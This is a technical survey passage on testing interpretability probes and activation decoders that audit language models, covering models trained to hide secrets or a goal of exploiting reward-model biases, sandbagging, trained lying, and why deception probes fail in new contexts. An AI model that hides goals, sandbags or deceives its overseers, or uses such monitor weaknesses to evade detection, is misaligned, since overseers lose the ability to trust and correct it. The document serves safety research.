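This confirms the NLA's account of the number but cannot confirm its descriptions of deception, because neither the arithmetic nor the graph establishes what the model intended. The evidence also comes from a single transcript. A tester could build a series of cases by varying both the problem and the false result, which would expose a decoder that favours certain numbers.

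### Models that hide a secret

Training a model to hold a secret produces as many cases as the tester wants. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made three kinds of model that use a piece of information but deny having it:

| Model | Secret | Evidence from behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold" or "moon" | When asked to hint at any word, the model hints at the secret one |
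| User Gender | The user's gender | The model answers questions correctly when the answer depends on the user's gender |
| Secret Side Constraint | An instruction written in Base64, a way of encoding text | The model follows new encoded instructions |

The Taboo model learned its secret word from 300 conversations that were full of hints but never contained the word. Other examples taught it not to reveal the secret. The team also added ten times as much unrelated chat, because training only on a narrow topic can leave an unrealistically obvious trace in the activations. On the behavioural tests, the trained models did about as well as the original models when the original models' prompt stated the secret.

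The trainers chose the secret, so we know the answer without relying on a probe. Keeping the secret out of the text is harder. A Taboo model's hints sometimes reveal the word, and the original Llama model could already decode some Base64. So the activations should come from prompts that don't elicit hints, and a model that sees only the text should try to guess the secret from the same material.

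A decoder may also name a secret word just because it often uses that word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested for this by counting how often their NLA named each word for models hiding a different one. Most words rarely appeared, but for Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with other secrets. If such a decoder named "book" for 60% of the activations from the model hiding it, that would be only 20 percentage points more than for models with other secrets.

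### How Activation Oracles performed

Karvonen and colleagues tested Activation Oracles on these models, using prompts that demanded the secret and received a harmless reply. The oracles identified the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation-based method. For the encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles were also better than earlier activation-based methods at identifying the user's gender.

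Cywiński and colleagues got their best results from simple methods that do not read activations, such as starting the model's reply with "My secret is:" and letting it continue. The oracles matched or beat the best such method on two of the three kinds of secret.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. An investigating agent given the oracle's descriptions scored 2 out of 5 on average, where a 2 means that it identified the topic of the training but not that the advice was harmful. It scored about the same with an earlier activation-based method that needs tuning for each task. Most of these models behaved normally outside their topic, so it is unclear whether any method could have scored higher.

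A third test used models trained on biographies of invented people. Given activations from a sentence containing only a person's name, the oracles named attributes such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The trained models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about these people but were close to chance on yes-or-no versions. This is mixed evidence that the models had the information in a usable form, so the oracles' failures are harder to interpret.

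*Telling FIBS* compares an oracle with a probe on eight models that deny having a planted goal or trait. The oracle's AUROC was 0.15 to 0.19 higher than the probe's for three models, 0.06 lower for one and about the same for four. The comparison is only rough because the two methods worked under different conditions.

### A hidden goal

In a harder case, the tester plants a motive instead of a fact. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to do whatever it believed would score highly with *reward models*, which grade another model's answers during training. The training text included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

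An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different sets of tools. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list the model's odd habits.

- Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved.
- With access to all the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded more often than those without one.
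- With access only to the pre-training data, which contained the invented documents, searching the data worked well and the NLA did not help.
- Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any of these settings.
- The NLA did not substantially increase the number of odd habits that the agents found.

The answer is known because the trainers chose the goal, though the model may not hold it. The model's replies show the chocolate but not the reason for it. If the model had learned only 47 separate habits, a decoder should mention chocolate but not reward models. The sparse autoencoder's features represented only individual biases, while the NLA often described the behaviour as exploiting known biases. The five biases left out of the further training can be used to test the same question through behaviour. If the model acts on those too, it must be using what it learned from the documents.

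The information in the NLA's output may instead have come from its own weights, since its verbalizer began as a copy of the trained model and so had indirectly learned about the fictional study. Two observations suggest the activations also mattered. The NLA mentioned reward models most often at the token just before the assistant's reply, and NLAs for a later layer did not mention them at all. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku would be a more direct test.

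Tools that succeed with one planted goal may not help auditors in general. *AuditBench* (2026) tests an investigating agent on 56 models with planted behaviours. Tools that worked well on their own often failed to improve the agent's results, and the agent did best with tools that don't read activations.

### Why silence does not show absence

An Activation Oracle may fail to report a trait that the activations contain. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on the original models, before anyone had added a secret trait. Someone auditing a finished model may have only the version with the trait, and would then have to train the oracle on that version.

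Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested what happens then. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained oracles on different versions. For models that gave hints and had no unrelated chat in their training, the results were:

| The oracle's training activations came from | Exact word named | Exact or related word named |
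|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

All the oracles did worse on models trained to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences were smaller. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but not "moon", and the reverse held for an oracle trained on a "moon" model.

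A probe on the oracle's activations could still tell the five words apart far better than chance, so the information had reached the oracle. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23, the oracle gave the correct word a higher probability again. The oracle often remained confident when it named a wrong word, so an auditor could not have relied on its confidence to spot the errors.

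Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same problem with other traits. They trained one oracle on a model that prefers Italian food and another on a model that mentions submarines whenever the topic is military. Each oracle mostly missed the trait of the model it was trained on when other models had that trait, but it detected the other trait about as well as an oracle trained on a neutral model did.

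They suggest an explanation, which they present as an intuition. Roughly, an activation for prompt x is a sum of three parts:

h(x) = m + t + d(x)

Here m is the model's average activation without the trait, t comes from the trait, and d(x) depends on the prompt. During the oracle's training, the correct answers depend only on d(x). If t is present in every training example, the oracle learns to ignore it along with m. If the oracle is trained on activations from a model without the trait, it doesn't learn to ignore t, so it can report t later.

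The NLA in the hidden-goal audit is an exception to this pattern, because it revealed the goal even though it began as a copy of the model with the goal. It differs from the oracles in its training method, target model and planted trait, and no experiment has yet tested these differences separately.

An oracle can also miss a hidden word because of the choice of prompt. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment, the oracle trained on the original model named the word 93% of the time when the activations came from hints. In a separate test on Gemma models by Fornasiere and colleagues, no oracle could recover a hidden word from unrelated prompts.

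The more often a readout detects a trait that is present, the more an auditor's suspicion should fall when it detects nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is hiding the word "leaf", and suppose the oracle never names that word by mistake. If the oracle detects a hidden word 94% of the time, not naming "leaf" lowers the probability to 0.06/(0.06 + 1), or about 6%. If it detects a hidden word 35% of the time, the probability falls only to 0.65/(0.65 + 1), or about 39%.

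### A checklist for one new probe

Suppose someone has built a probe for whether a model takes the user to be a child or an adult, using conversations in which users state their age. Cywiński and colleagues note that their training method for gender can be adapted to age, which allows the following test:

1. **Fix the answer.** Train eight copies of the model, four to reply as if the user were a child and four as if the user were an adult. Teach all of them to deny knowing the user's age, and use several training methods in each group.
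2. **Check the behaviour.** Ask each copy to choose between options that suit different ages, such as two films. Replace any copy that chooses as the original model does, since its reading can't count for or against the probe.
3. **Keep the text the same.** Give every copy the same prompts, such as "What should I do this weekend?", and read the activation before the reply begins. A text-only classifier can't tell the copies apart. If the probe can't either, that counts against it.
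4. **Test whether the probe tracks writing style.** Rewrite the prompts in childish language and repeat the behavioural check. If a copy still chooses films for an adult but the probe now reads "child", the probe is responding to the style.
5. **Test whether the probe reacts to any fine-tuning.** Train further copies to hide something unrelated, such as the user's favourite sport. If their scores differ from the original model's as much as those of the age copies do, the probe is not specific to age.
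6. **Investigate a failure.** If the probe can't separate the copies, fit a new one on six of them and test it on the other two, repeating this with different pairs. If the new probe works, the information was there and the original probe missed it. If it also fails, try other layers and tokens before concluding that the activations don't contain the information.

Each copy should count as one test, because a hundred prompts to the same copy are not a hundred independent tests. A probe that ranks the eight copies at random has a 1 in 70 chance of putting all four "child" copies above all four "adult" copies. With three copies of each kind, the chance is 1 in 20.

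### Planted and natural traits

A planted trait may look different in the activations from one that arises by itself. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless traits in small models from the OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a fixation on submarines. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often.

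An investigating model using an Activation Oracle identified the trait 41.1% of the time on average. The average fell to 16.3% for new models trained on the outputs of models that already had a trait, and to 10.8% for models that had acquired the trait during ordinary post-training, which is probably closer to how an unwanted trait would arise. Mixing in unrelated data, a common way to make planted traits more realistic, did not consistently make them harder to detect.

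One possible reason is that fine-tuning on a trait often uses text in an unusual style, which leaves its own trace. A model that learns from another model's ordinary-looking replies would not pick up that trace. The models had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. The oracle also received the difference between the activations of the model with the trait and those of an earlier version without it, an advantage auditors often lack.

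A tester can partly allow for this by planting the same trait in several ways and reporting the lowest detection rate as well as the average. But even the lowest rate applies only to planted traits, and a trait that arises by itself could be harder to detect than any of them.

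## Testing a probe in a context it was not trained on

To test a probe in a new context, a tester freezes it, runs it on entire contexts that its builder never used, and compares its performance with that of a probe trained in those contexts. Published results are mixed. Probes trained on synthetic conversations to detect high stakes kept an average AUROC above 0.91 on outside datasets, while many deception probes fell to chance or ranked deceptive examples below honest ones. Most studies tried only a few contexts, so a probe that succeeded in them could still fail often in others.

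### The protocol

Suppose a phone company has a probe that detects angry customers from a language model's activations on their emails. A bank that uses the same model wants to run the probe on its live chats. The test would go as follows:

1. Name the intended context: chats between the bank's customers and its assistant, in English and Spanish.
2. List how it differs from the training context. Here the topic, the length of the messages, one of the languages and the assistant's instructions all change.
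3. Collect labelled test sets that cover these differences. Some should change one thing at a time, such as emails to the phone company in Spanish, and at least one should change everything at once.
4. Hold out whole contexts, not random examples from a pool.
5. Fix the layer, the pooling over tokens, the threshold and which end of the score means "angry" before seeing any result from the test contexts.
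6. Train a probe in each available context, test it in every other one, and put the scores in a matrix.
7. In each test context, also score a probe trained there and a text-only baseline.
8. Report the worst score as well as the average.

Test sets that change one thing at a time help locate a failure. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used this approach. One of their probes reads the activation where a model answers yes or no to the question "Did you lie?". They measured its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, which is 0.5 for guessing. The median was 0.81 on models prompted to lie about trivia, but 0.65 on models trained to hide something, such as what they assume about the user's gender.

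Either the new kind of lie or the training could have caused this drop. The team therefore prompted an ordinary model to hide an assumption about the user's gender. The probe scored 0.85, which points to the training as the cause. Another probe scored 0.50 on the same prompted model, so the new kind of lie alone was enough to make it fail.

### Holding out whole contexts

A random split of one dataset only tests whether a probe works on other examples from the same dataset. If most of the angry emails came through a complaints form with a standard opening line, most of the held-out angry emails would contain that line too, and a probe could score well just by detecting it. In *Latent Undertow*, random splits hid most of the variation between datasets.

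The tester should hold out the largest unit that will be new when the probe is used, which may be a topic, a sentence template, a system prompt or an entire task. Cooney and colleagues tuned their detectors with 10 prompts that encouraged honesty and 10 that encouraged lying, then tested them with 64 new prompts of each kind and different trivia questions. This held out the prompts but not the task, because the tuning and test examples were all trivia questions. The drop on the trained models appeared only when the team also changed the task.

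### Fixing the layer and the threshold

Whether a probe works in a new context can depend on the layer it reads. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models to distinguish answers given under honest instructions from answers given under instructions to lie. The training answers had no special style, but the test answers were in styles such as childlike or sarcastic. In the 27B model, a probe at layer 27 had an average AUROC of 0.485 on four of these styles. In a later experiment, a probe trained on the same plain data reached 0.921 on the same four styles at layer 34. Kumar had chosen the layer again for that experiment while training on styled answers, and attributes the difference to the change of layer.

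Held-out examples from the training context are not always a good guide to which layer to use either. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on such examples. For most probes this was near the middle of the network, but for two of them it was layers 4 and 5. They considered these too early and instead used the layers that did best on a role-play dataset, 22 and 36. A cleaner solution is to make all such choices in a separate development context, used for neither training nor testing.

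*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B with pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair contain the same factual statement as the model's reply, but one system prompt demands honesty and the other dishonesty. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) explains that the training leaves out the last five tokens of each reply, so the probe cannot learn from whether the statement turns out to be true. In new contexts such as role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, the 2025 paper reported AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999 and detection of at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%.

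Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the detection rate only by copying what looks like a mistake in the released code. A reply's score is the average of the probe's scores over its tokens, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of these averages for ordinary replies. The code instead took the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled over all replies. With the corrected threshold, the detection rate on the role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The mistake did not affect the reported AUROCs.

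A probe built with Goldowsky-Dill's method had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of 0.52 on the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to hide something. The probe did little better than guessing at the threshold the team had chosen, which was set so that 1% of ordinary replies would score above it. A transfer test should therefore report both AUROC and balanced accuracy.

### Reading the matrix

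Kumar's study contains a small but complete matrix. It uses three datasets: factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely, role-play scenarios in which a character may deceive, and answers that contradict what the model seems to believe. For Gemma 3 27B, the AUROCs were:

| Training context | Tested on instructed answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
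|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed answers | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

The three deception probes look perfect on the diagonal, where the training and test contexts are the same. The other six cells average 0.42, and the lowest is 0.147, an almost complete reversal of the correct ranking. The role-play probe works moderately well on instructed answers but ranks contradicted beliefs mostly backwards, so the near-chance average does not mean that the probes are guessing.

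Reversing the score would fix a reversed cell, but knowing to do this requires labels from the new context. The bank in the example would have no such labels until it labelled some chats.

Transfer can also work in one direction and fail in the other. The role-play probe scored 0.774 on instructed answers, but the probe trained on instructed answers scored 0.460 on role-play. A study that tested only one direction could have reported a partial success or a failure, depending on the direction. Transfer also depends on the size of the model. In Gemma 3 4B, the role-play probe scored 0.874 on instructed answers and 0.854 on contradicted beliefs, so someone who tested only that model might have concluded that role-play is a good training context for deception probes in general.

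Each probe in the matrix reads the layer that suited its own training context, which might explain some of the failures. Kumar checked this in the two largest models by retraining the probes at the layer that suited the test context. Even then, the 27B model's probe trained on contradicted beliefs scored only 0.298 on instructed answers. Kumar's averages for this check do not agree with the matrix, so the individual results are safer to use.

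An independent test in 2026 built a similar matrix from the role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging datasets in Goldowsky-Dill's study, using five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On held-out examples from the training dataset, each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. When the probes were tested on a different dataset, the average was 0.468. In all five models, probes trained on role-play usually ranked the sandbagging examples in the wrong order, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

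These results do not contradict those for the 70B model, because the training data and the models were both different. The small models also processed replies written by the 70B model instead of generating their own. The role-play data are free dialogue and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, so a probe could have learned something about the format.

### Comparing with a local probe and with the text

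When a probe scores poorly in a new context, training a second probe on labelled examples from that context helps to show whether the first one missed information that the activations contain. A text-only baseline should be trained on the same context as the original probe, because training it on examples from the new context, such as a bank's chats, would give it an unfair advantage.

Some possible AUROCs for the bank's chats illustrate how to combine the three scores:

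| Original probe | Probe trained on the chats | Text-only baseline | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.75 | The probe transfers, and the activations add something to the wording |
| 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.75 | The activations contain the information, but the original probe misses it |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | A linear probe cannot read the concept at this layer, or the labels are poor |
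| 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | The probe works, but may add nothing to the wording |

Beating a weak baseline is poor evidence that a probe detects anything beyond the text. Kumar's baseline, a classifier that used word counts, did worse than guessing for the two largest models, scoring below 0.5 even on the dataset it was trained on.

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 comparison on Llama-2-13b-chat, made the probe trained in the test context part of its measure. For each test dataset, it found the best probe trained on that dataset and used its accuracy as the standard:

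recovered accuracy = accuracy of the transferred probe / accuracy of the best local probe

If a transferred probe is right 76% of the time and the best local probe 95%, the recovered accuracy is 80%.

The comparison covered about 1,500 probes, combining 18 datasets, 8 fitting methods and 10 layers. Each probe was trained on 400 questions. The datasets came from three earlier papers and included film reviews, news topics, science questions and simple statements about cities. Probes in early layers did poorly. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy on other datasets. The best probe used a difference in means at layer 21 and was trained on a dataset about the topics of encyclopedia entries. It recovered 92.8% of the accuracy on average. The difference in means corrected for scatter transferred noticeably worse than the other methods.

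A weak probe can have a high recovered accuracy. If the best local probe is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no task, random guessing recovers 50/60, or 83%, of its accuracy. Papers should therefore report raw accuracy as well. The best probe in the comparison was also selected from 1,500 candidates by their results on other examples from the same 18 datasets. The 92.8% shows what was possible on those datasets, but it may be too high an estimate for a new one.

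The comparison also included tests of the probes on questions designed to make common misconceptions sound plausible. Of the probes that recovered more than 80% of the accuracy, 94.6% appeared to detect more than how likely a statement was, but many of them did worse than simply asking the model for a calibrated answer.

### Why the sample size is the number of contexts

Suppose a probe fails in a fraction f of all the contexts where people might use it. The tester must decide beforehand what counts as a failure, for example an AUROC below 0.8. If the tester picks n contexts at random, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives an upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence:

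f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Contexts tested, all without failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

A probe that passes in all 6 contexts tested might still fail in more than a third of other contexts. If it fails in one of the 6, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to 58%.

The number of examples does not appear in the formula. Labelling another 10,000 chats from the same bank would give a more precise score for that bank but would say almost nothing about a hospital. The figures from *Latent Undertow* show how little the extra examples help. Suppose accuracy varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the sampling error within each context is 0.01. The standard error of the average over 6 contexts is then

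√((0.25² + 0.01²)/6) ≈ 0.10

Removing the sampling error completely would leave it at 0.10. Testing 24 contexts instead of 6 would halve it to 0.05.

Both calculations assume that the tester drew the contexts at random from those where people will use the probe. Researchers usually take existing datasets instead, and these may be easier or more alike than the contexts of use. To come closer to a random sample, the bank could list its branches, products and languages, draw combinations at random, and label some chats from each.

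Testing a probe in related contexts also gives less information than testing it in independent ones. The 18 datasets in the 2024 comparison formed three clusters that matched the papers they came from, probably because each paper used its own question format. The 30 cross-dataset scores from the small models likewise come from only 3 datasets, with 6 pairs tested in each of 5 models.

### High-stakes conversations

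*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports one of the best transfer results. Its probes detect conversations in which the model's actions could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. To create the training data, GPT-4o first generated high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then wrote messages for each in various tones, lengths, languages and styles. The team removed ambiguous examples and those that a word-count classifier could recognise from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

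The team tested the probes on six outside datasets of 86 to 2,984 examples each, including medical records, conversations between doctors and patients, tool use, and messages about mental health. Probes at layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B reached an average AUROC above 0.91. The best designs combined information from all tokens, while a probe on the last token consistently did poorly.

Although the average AUROC was 0.91, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model that read only the text. A single word could also cause a false positive. The probe flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but no longer flagged it after the team deleted "emergency".

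The test was also not fully independent. The team chose its main design using results on development examples from four of the six datasets, so only the other two were completely new. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so part of the agreement between the probe and the test labels may come from how GPT-4o classifies high stakes. The team compared samples of the labels with human judgements and found substantial agreement. Even if the probe had passed in all six contexts and these were a random sample, the upper bound on its failure rate across new contexts would be 39%.

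A probe trained on artificial data improved significantly after further training on only 32 labelled examples from the test context. With more such examples, it outperformed the best prompted language model. Because the probe has now been trained on examples from the test context, the tester needs other examples for the final score, and that score no longer shows how well the probe works without labels from that context.

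In a five-week project, Wiryadi (2026) changed only the language of the test datasets, translating them into Indonesian. Without retraining, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.9046 to 0.8957 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.8972 to 0.8873 on Gemma 3 12B. The translation lowered AUROC by about 1%, whereas moving from artificial training data to the outside datasets had lowered it by between 6% and 13%. Testing only in a new language would therefore have greatly underestimated the loss in real use.

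### Deception and lies

Deception and lie detectors have mostly done worse in such tests, though disputed labels explain some of the errors. *Liars' Bench*, by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), tests detectors on both prompted and trained lying. According to Cooney and colleagues, probes of Goldowsky-Dill's type and classifiers that use unrelated follow-up questions were close to chance in many of its settings. The balanced accuracy of these two kinds of detector fell from 0.85 for both on prompted lies to 0.52 and 0.50 on Cooney and colleagues' own trained models.

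Some tests make transfer look better than it is. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight probes from earlier work on models given 15 personas whose beliefs conflict with the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the easier version, the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. In the harder version, true and false answers followed the same persona prompt.

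The table shows average AUROCs over the personas on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt (Cundy and Gleave) | 0.906 | 0.901 |
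| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| The same, plus instructions to answer wrongly (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Most of the probes look useful in the easier test, but in the harder one, two of them rank true and false answers worse than guessing would. The new probe, in the last row, was trained on statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols. In a third of its training examples, the system prompt instructed the model to give the wrong answer, but the label depended only on whether the answer was true. The probe scored at least 0.900 in both tests on all three models in the study.

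This result is strong for such a simple probe. However, von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove weaknesses they had found in older probes, and the harder persona test partly depends on the same weaknesses. They expect that the probe could still fail under other changes of context. They tested only single replies, not conversations in which a model gradually drifts into a persona. Their labels treat any false statement by a persona as a lie, whatever the model intended.

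Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, studied how well lie detectors transfer between kinds of lie. They used whole language models from the Gemma 3 family rather than probes, and fine-tuned them to detect whether a transcript contains a lie. They collected lies in 12 settings, including false claims made under pressure, agreement with a user's mistake and deliberately bad chess moves. They trained each detector on half of the lie types and tested it on the other half.

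On the lie types included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, hardly better than asking the original model. Neither longer training nor combining more lie types closed the gap. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no training. These detectors could adjust many parts of a language model, so the failure to transfer is not limited to linear probes.

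The exceptions involved similar lies. A detector trained on one kind of false denial of ability also worked on chess sandbagging, and sycophancy detectors worked on other forms of sycophancy. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never detected sandbagging. Hopkins and colleagues concluded that surface similarity between lies predicted transfer better than their own categories did.

### Designs that transferred

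The persona tests show the clearest pattern. Three probes scored above 0.88 in both versions, and their scores fell by at most 0.014 when the prompt no longer revealed the answer. All three were trained on data in which true and false replies followed the same kinds of prompt, so the label could not be inferred from the prompt. The probes whose scores fell sharply were trained on data in which one system prompt required honesty and another required dishonesty.

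Variety in the training data helps if the data already varies in the way the new context differs, such as in language or style. The high-stakes probes were trained on messages in many styles and languages, and Wiryadi found that they lost little performance in Indonesian. When Kumar added four styles to the training data for the 27B model, the average AUROC on four unseen styles rose from 0.921 to 0.983.

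Other kinds of variety brought no improvement. Cooney and colleagues retrained Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe on a wider range of instructions and tested it on prompted lies in about 30 models. The median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with large gains on some models and large losses on others. Hopkins and colleagues also found that mixing lie types did not improve transfer. Variety may still help, but adding datasets without knowing which difference they cover does not reliably improve transfer.

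The concept may matter as much as the design. A reader can usually tell from a conversation's text whether the stakes are high, but whether a model is lying depends partly on what it believes. The successful studies also used different models, labels and test sets from the unsuccessful ones, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the training data. The persona tests come closest to a fair comparison because every probe was tested on the same models and answers, but the probes also differed in how they combined tokens and which layer they read.

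## Why probes fail in new contexts, and what repairs them

A probe usually fails in a new context because it relied on something that accompanied the concept in training but no longer does. The activations often still contain the concept, so better training data, fewer directions or a new threshold can make the probe work again. Each cause of failure affects the probe's scores differently, which helps a tester choose the right repair.

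### Aliasing

Aliasing means that two concepts have the same labels in the training data. A probe may then learn either concept or a mixture of both, and its training score can't show which.

In the toy probe with weights w = (4, 4), for example, the first coordinate represents truth. Suppose the second represents whether a statement matches the answer the prompt asks for. All the training prompts asked for true answers, so the two coordinates varied together and got equal weight.

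Now suppose the prompt tells the model to lie. True statements lie at (1, −3), because they are still true but no longer match the requested answer, and false ones lie at (−1, 3). The table shows how the original probe and a repaired one score the average statement of each kind:

| Statement | Activation | Score with (4, 4) | Score with (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, honest prompt | (2, 2) | 16 | 4 |
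| False, honest prompt | (−2, −2) | −16 | −4 |
| True, told to lie | (1, −3) | −8 | 6 |
| False, told to lie | (−1, 3) | 8 | −6 |

When the model is told to lie, the original probe ranks every false statement above every true one, so its AUROC is 0. Truth can still be read from the activations, since the first coordinate alone would separate true statements from false ones. Reversing the probe to (−4, −4) would make it work in this context but fail in the original one.

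Training the probe on both contexts fixes this. With equal numbers of statements from each, true statements average (1.5, −0.5) and false ones average (−1.5, 0.5). The difference in means is then (3, −1), which classifies all four cases correctly.

The proportion of training examples from each context matters. If a share p comes from honest prompts, the weights are 2(1 + p, 5p − 3), and the probe ranks statements correctly in both contexts only if p is between 1/3 and about 0.71. At p = 0.9 the weights are (3.8, 3), and a true statement under an instruction to lie still gets a negative score, −5.2. Adding a few examples from the second context may therefore not be enough. Someone who has only a few can compute the averages separately in each context and give both contexts equal weight.

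### Randomised answer codes

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows the same reversal in real models. In each trial, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally prompts could learn either.

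The probe reads the activation just before the answer, so if the model answered with the digit itself, the probe could also learn which symbol the model was about to write. To prevent this, each prompt assigns letters to the digits, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the letters change at random between trials.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it gave rivals the wrong answer every time. A last-layer probe trained only on ally prompts averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival prompts over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 in all three runs. Four other reward-trained models, including a Llama and a Qwen, gave similar results.

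With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit must have an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, whatever the model represents. The low AUROC therefore doesn't by itself show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

Aliasing can reverse a probe but does not always do so. Two other reward-trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and in those models the ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. In several models where the ally-only probe was reversed at the last layer, it scored 1.000 at earlier layers. Reading an earlier layer might therefore also work, but finding the right one requires labelled rival prompts.

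The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from breaking the alias. Training it also required labelled examples of the model deceiving rivals, which nobody has for a model that hasn't yet been caught deceiving them. Since the prompt states the bit, the probe may just be reading a copy of it.

To test for copying, Jayabahu used prompts in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. When Gemma-2-9B was instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers. When the prompt stated the bit, probes could read it by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but the model deceived rivals less reliably on the queue task, so the test does not fully reproduce the main result.

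Refitting a probe for each prompt can also make it look as if the prompt's wording has reversed the model's representation of truth. Jayabahu tried 14 versions of a system prompt on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes refitted for each version using only ally prompts had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival prompts, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, both probes were right on every held-out ally prompt, but on rival prompts the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

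Freezing the probe is not always better, though. When Jayabahu moved a frozen mixed probe from stated bits to inferred ones, its AUROC fell to 0.282 in the reward-trained Gemma, while new probes reached 1.000. Testers should therefore report results from both frozen and new probes before they attribute a difference to the model.

### Finding an alias in existing data

Testing the probe on examples where the two concepts have different labels can reveal aliasing. The original dataset sometimes contains such examples. In Kumar's study of Gemma 3, the model gave the correct answer in 29% to 41% of the cases where the prompt told it to lie. A probe that detected false answers should classify these cases as honest. But in both the 4B and 27B models, the AUROC was at least 0.998 on both these cases and successful lies. The probe seems to detect the instruction to lie, or the model's intention to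 follow it, rather than whether the answer is false.

Aliasing can also be partial, with the second concept predicting the label only some of the time. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays, using nine collections in seven languages. In the Italian collection, 775 of 806 essays were at the two lower-middle levels, A2 and B1. In one English collection, 373 of 488 were at B2 or above. A probe could therefore predict the level fairly well by identifying the collection.

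Quadratic weighted kappa measured the probes' agreement with the correct levels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The probes averaged 0.587 when trained on all the collections, but 0.379 on a collection held out from training. On held-out collections, they scored only 0.043 higher than a baseline that used the lengths of essays, sentences and words. Small neural networks used as probes failed in the same way, so the straight boundary of a linear probe was not the problem.

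Training on eight collections did not prevent this, because each still had its own mix of levels, topics and raters. A better training set would have the same mix of levels in every collection, so that recognising the collection would not help the probe predict the level. Building one would require new data, because the Italian collection has only two essays at B2.

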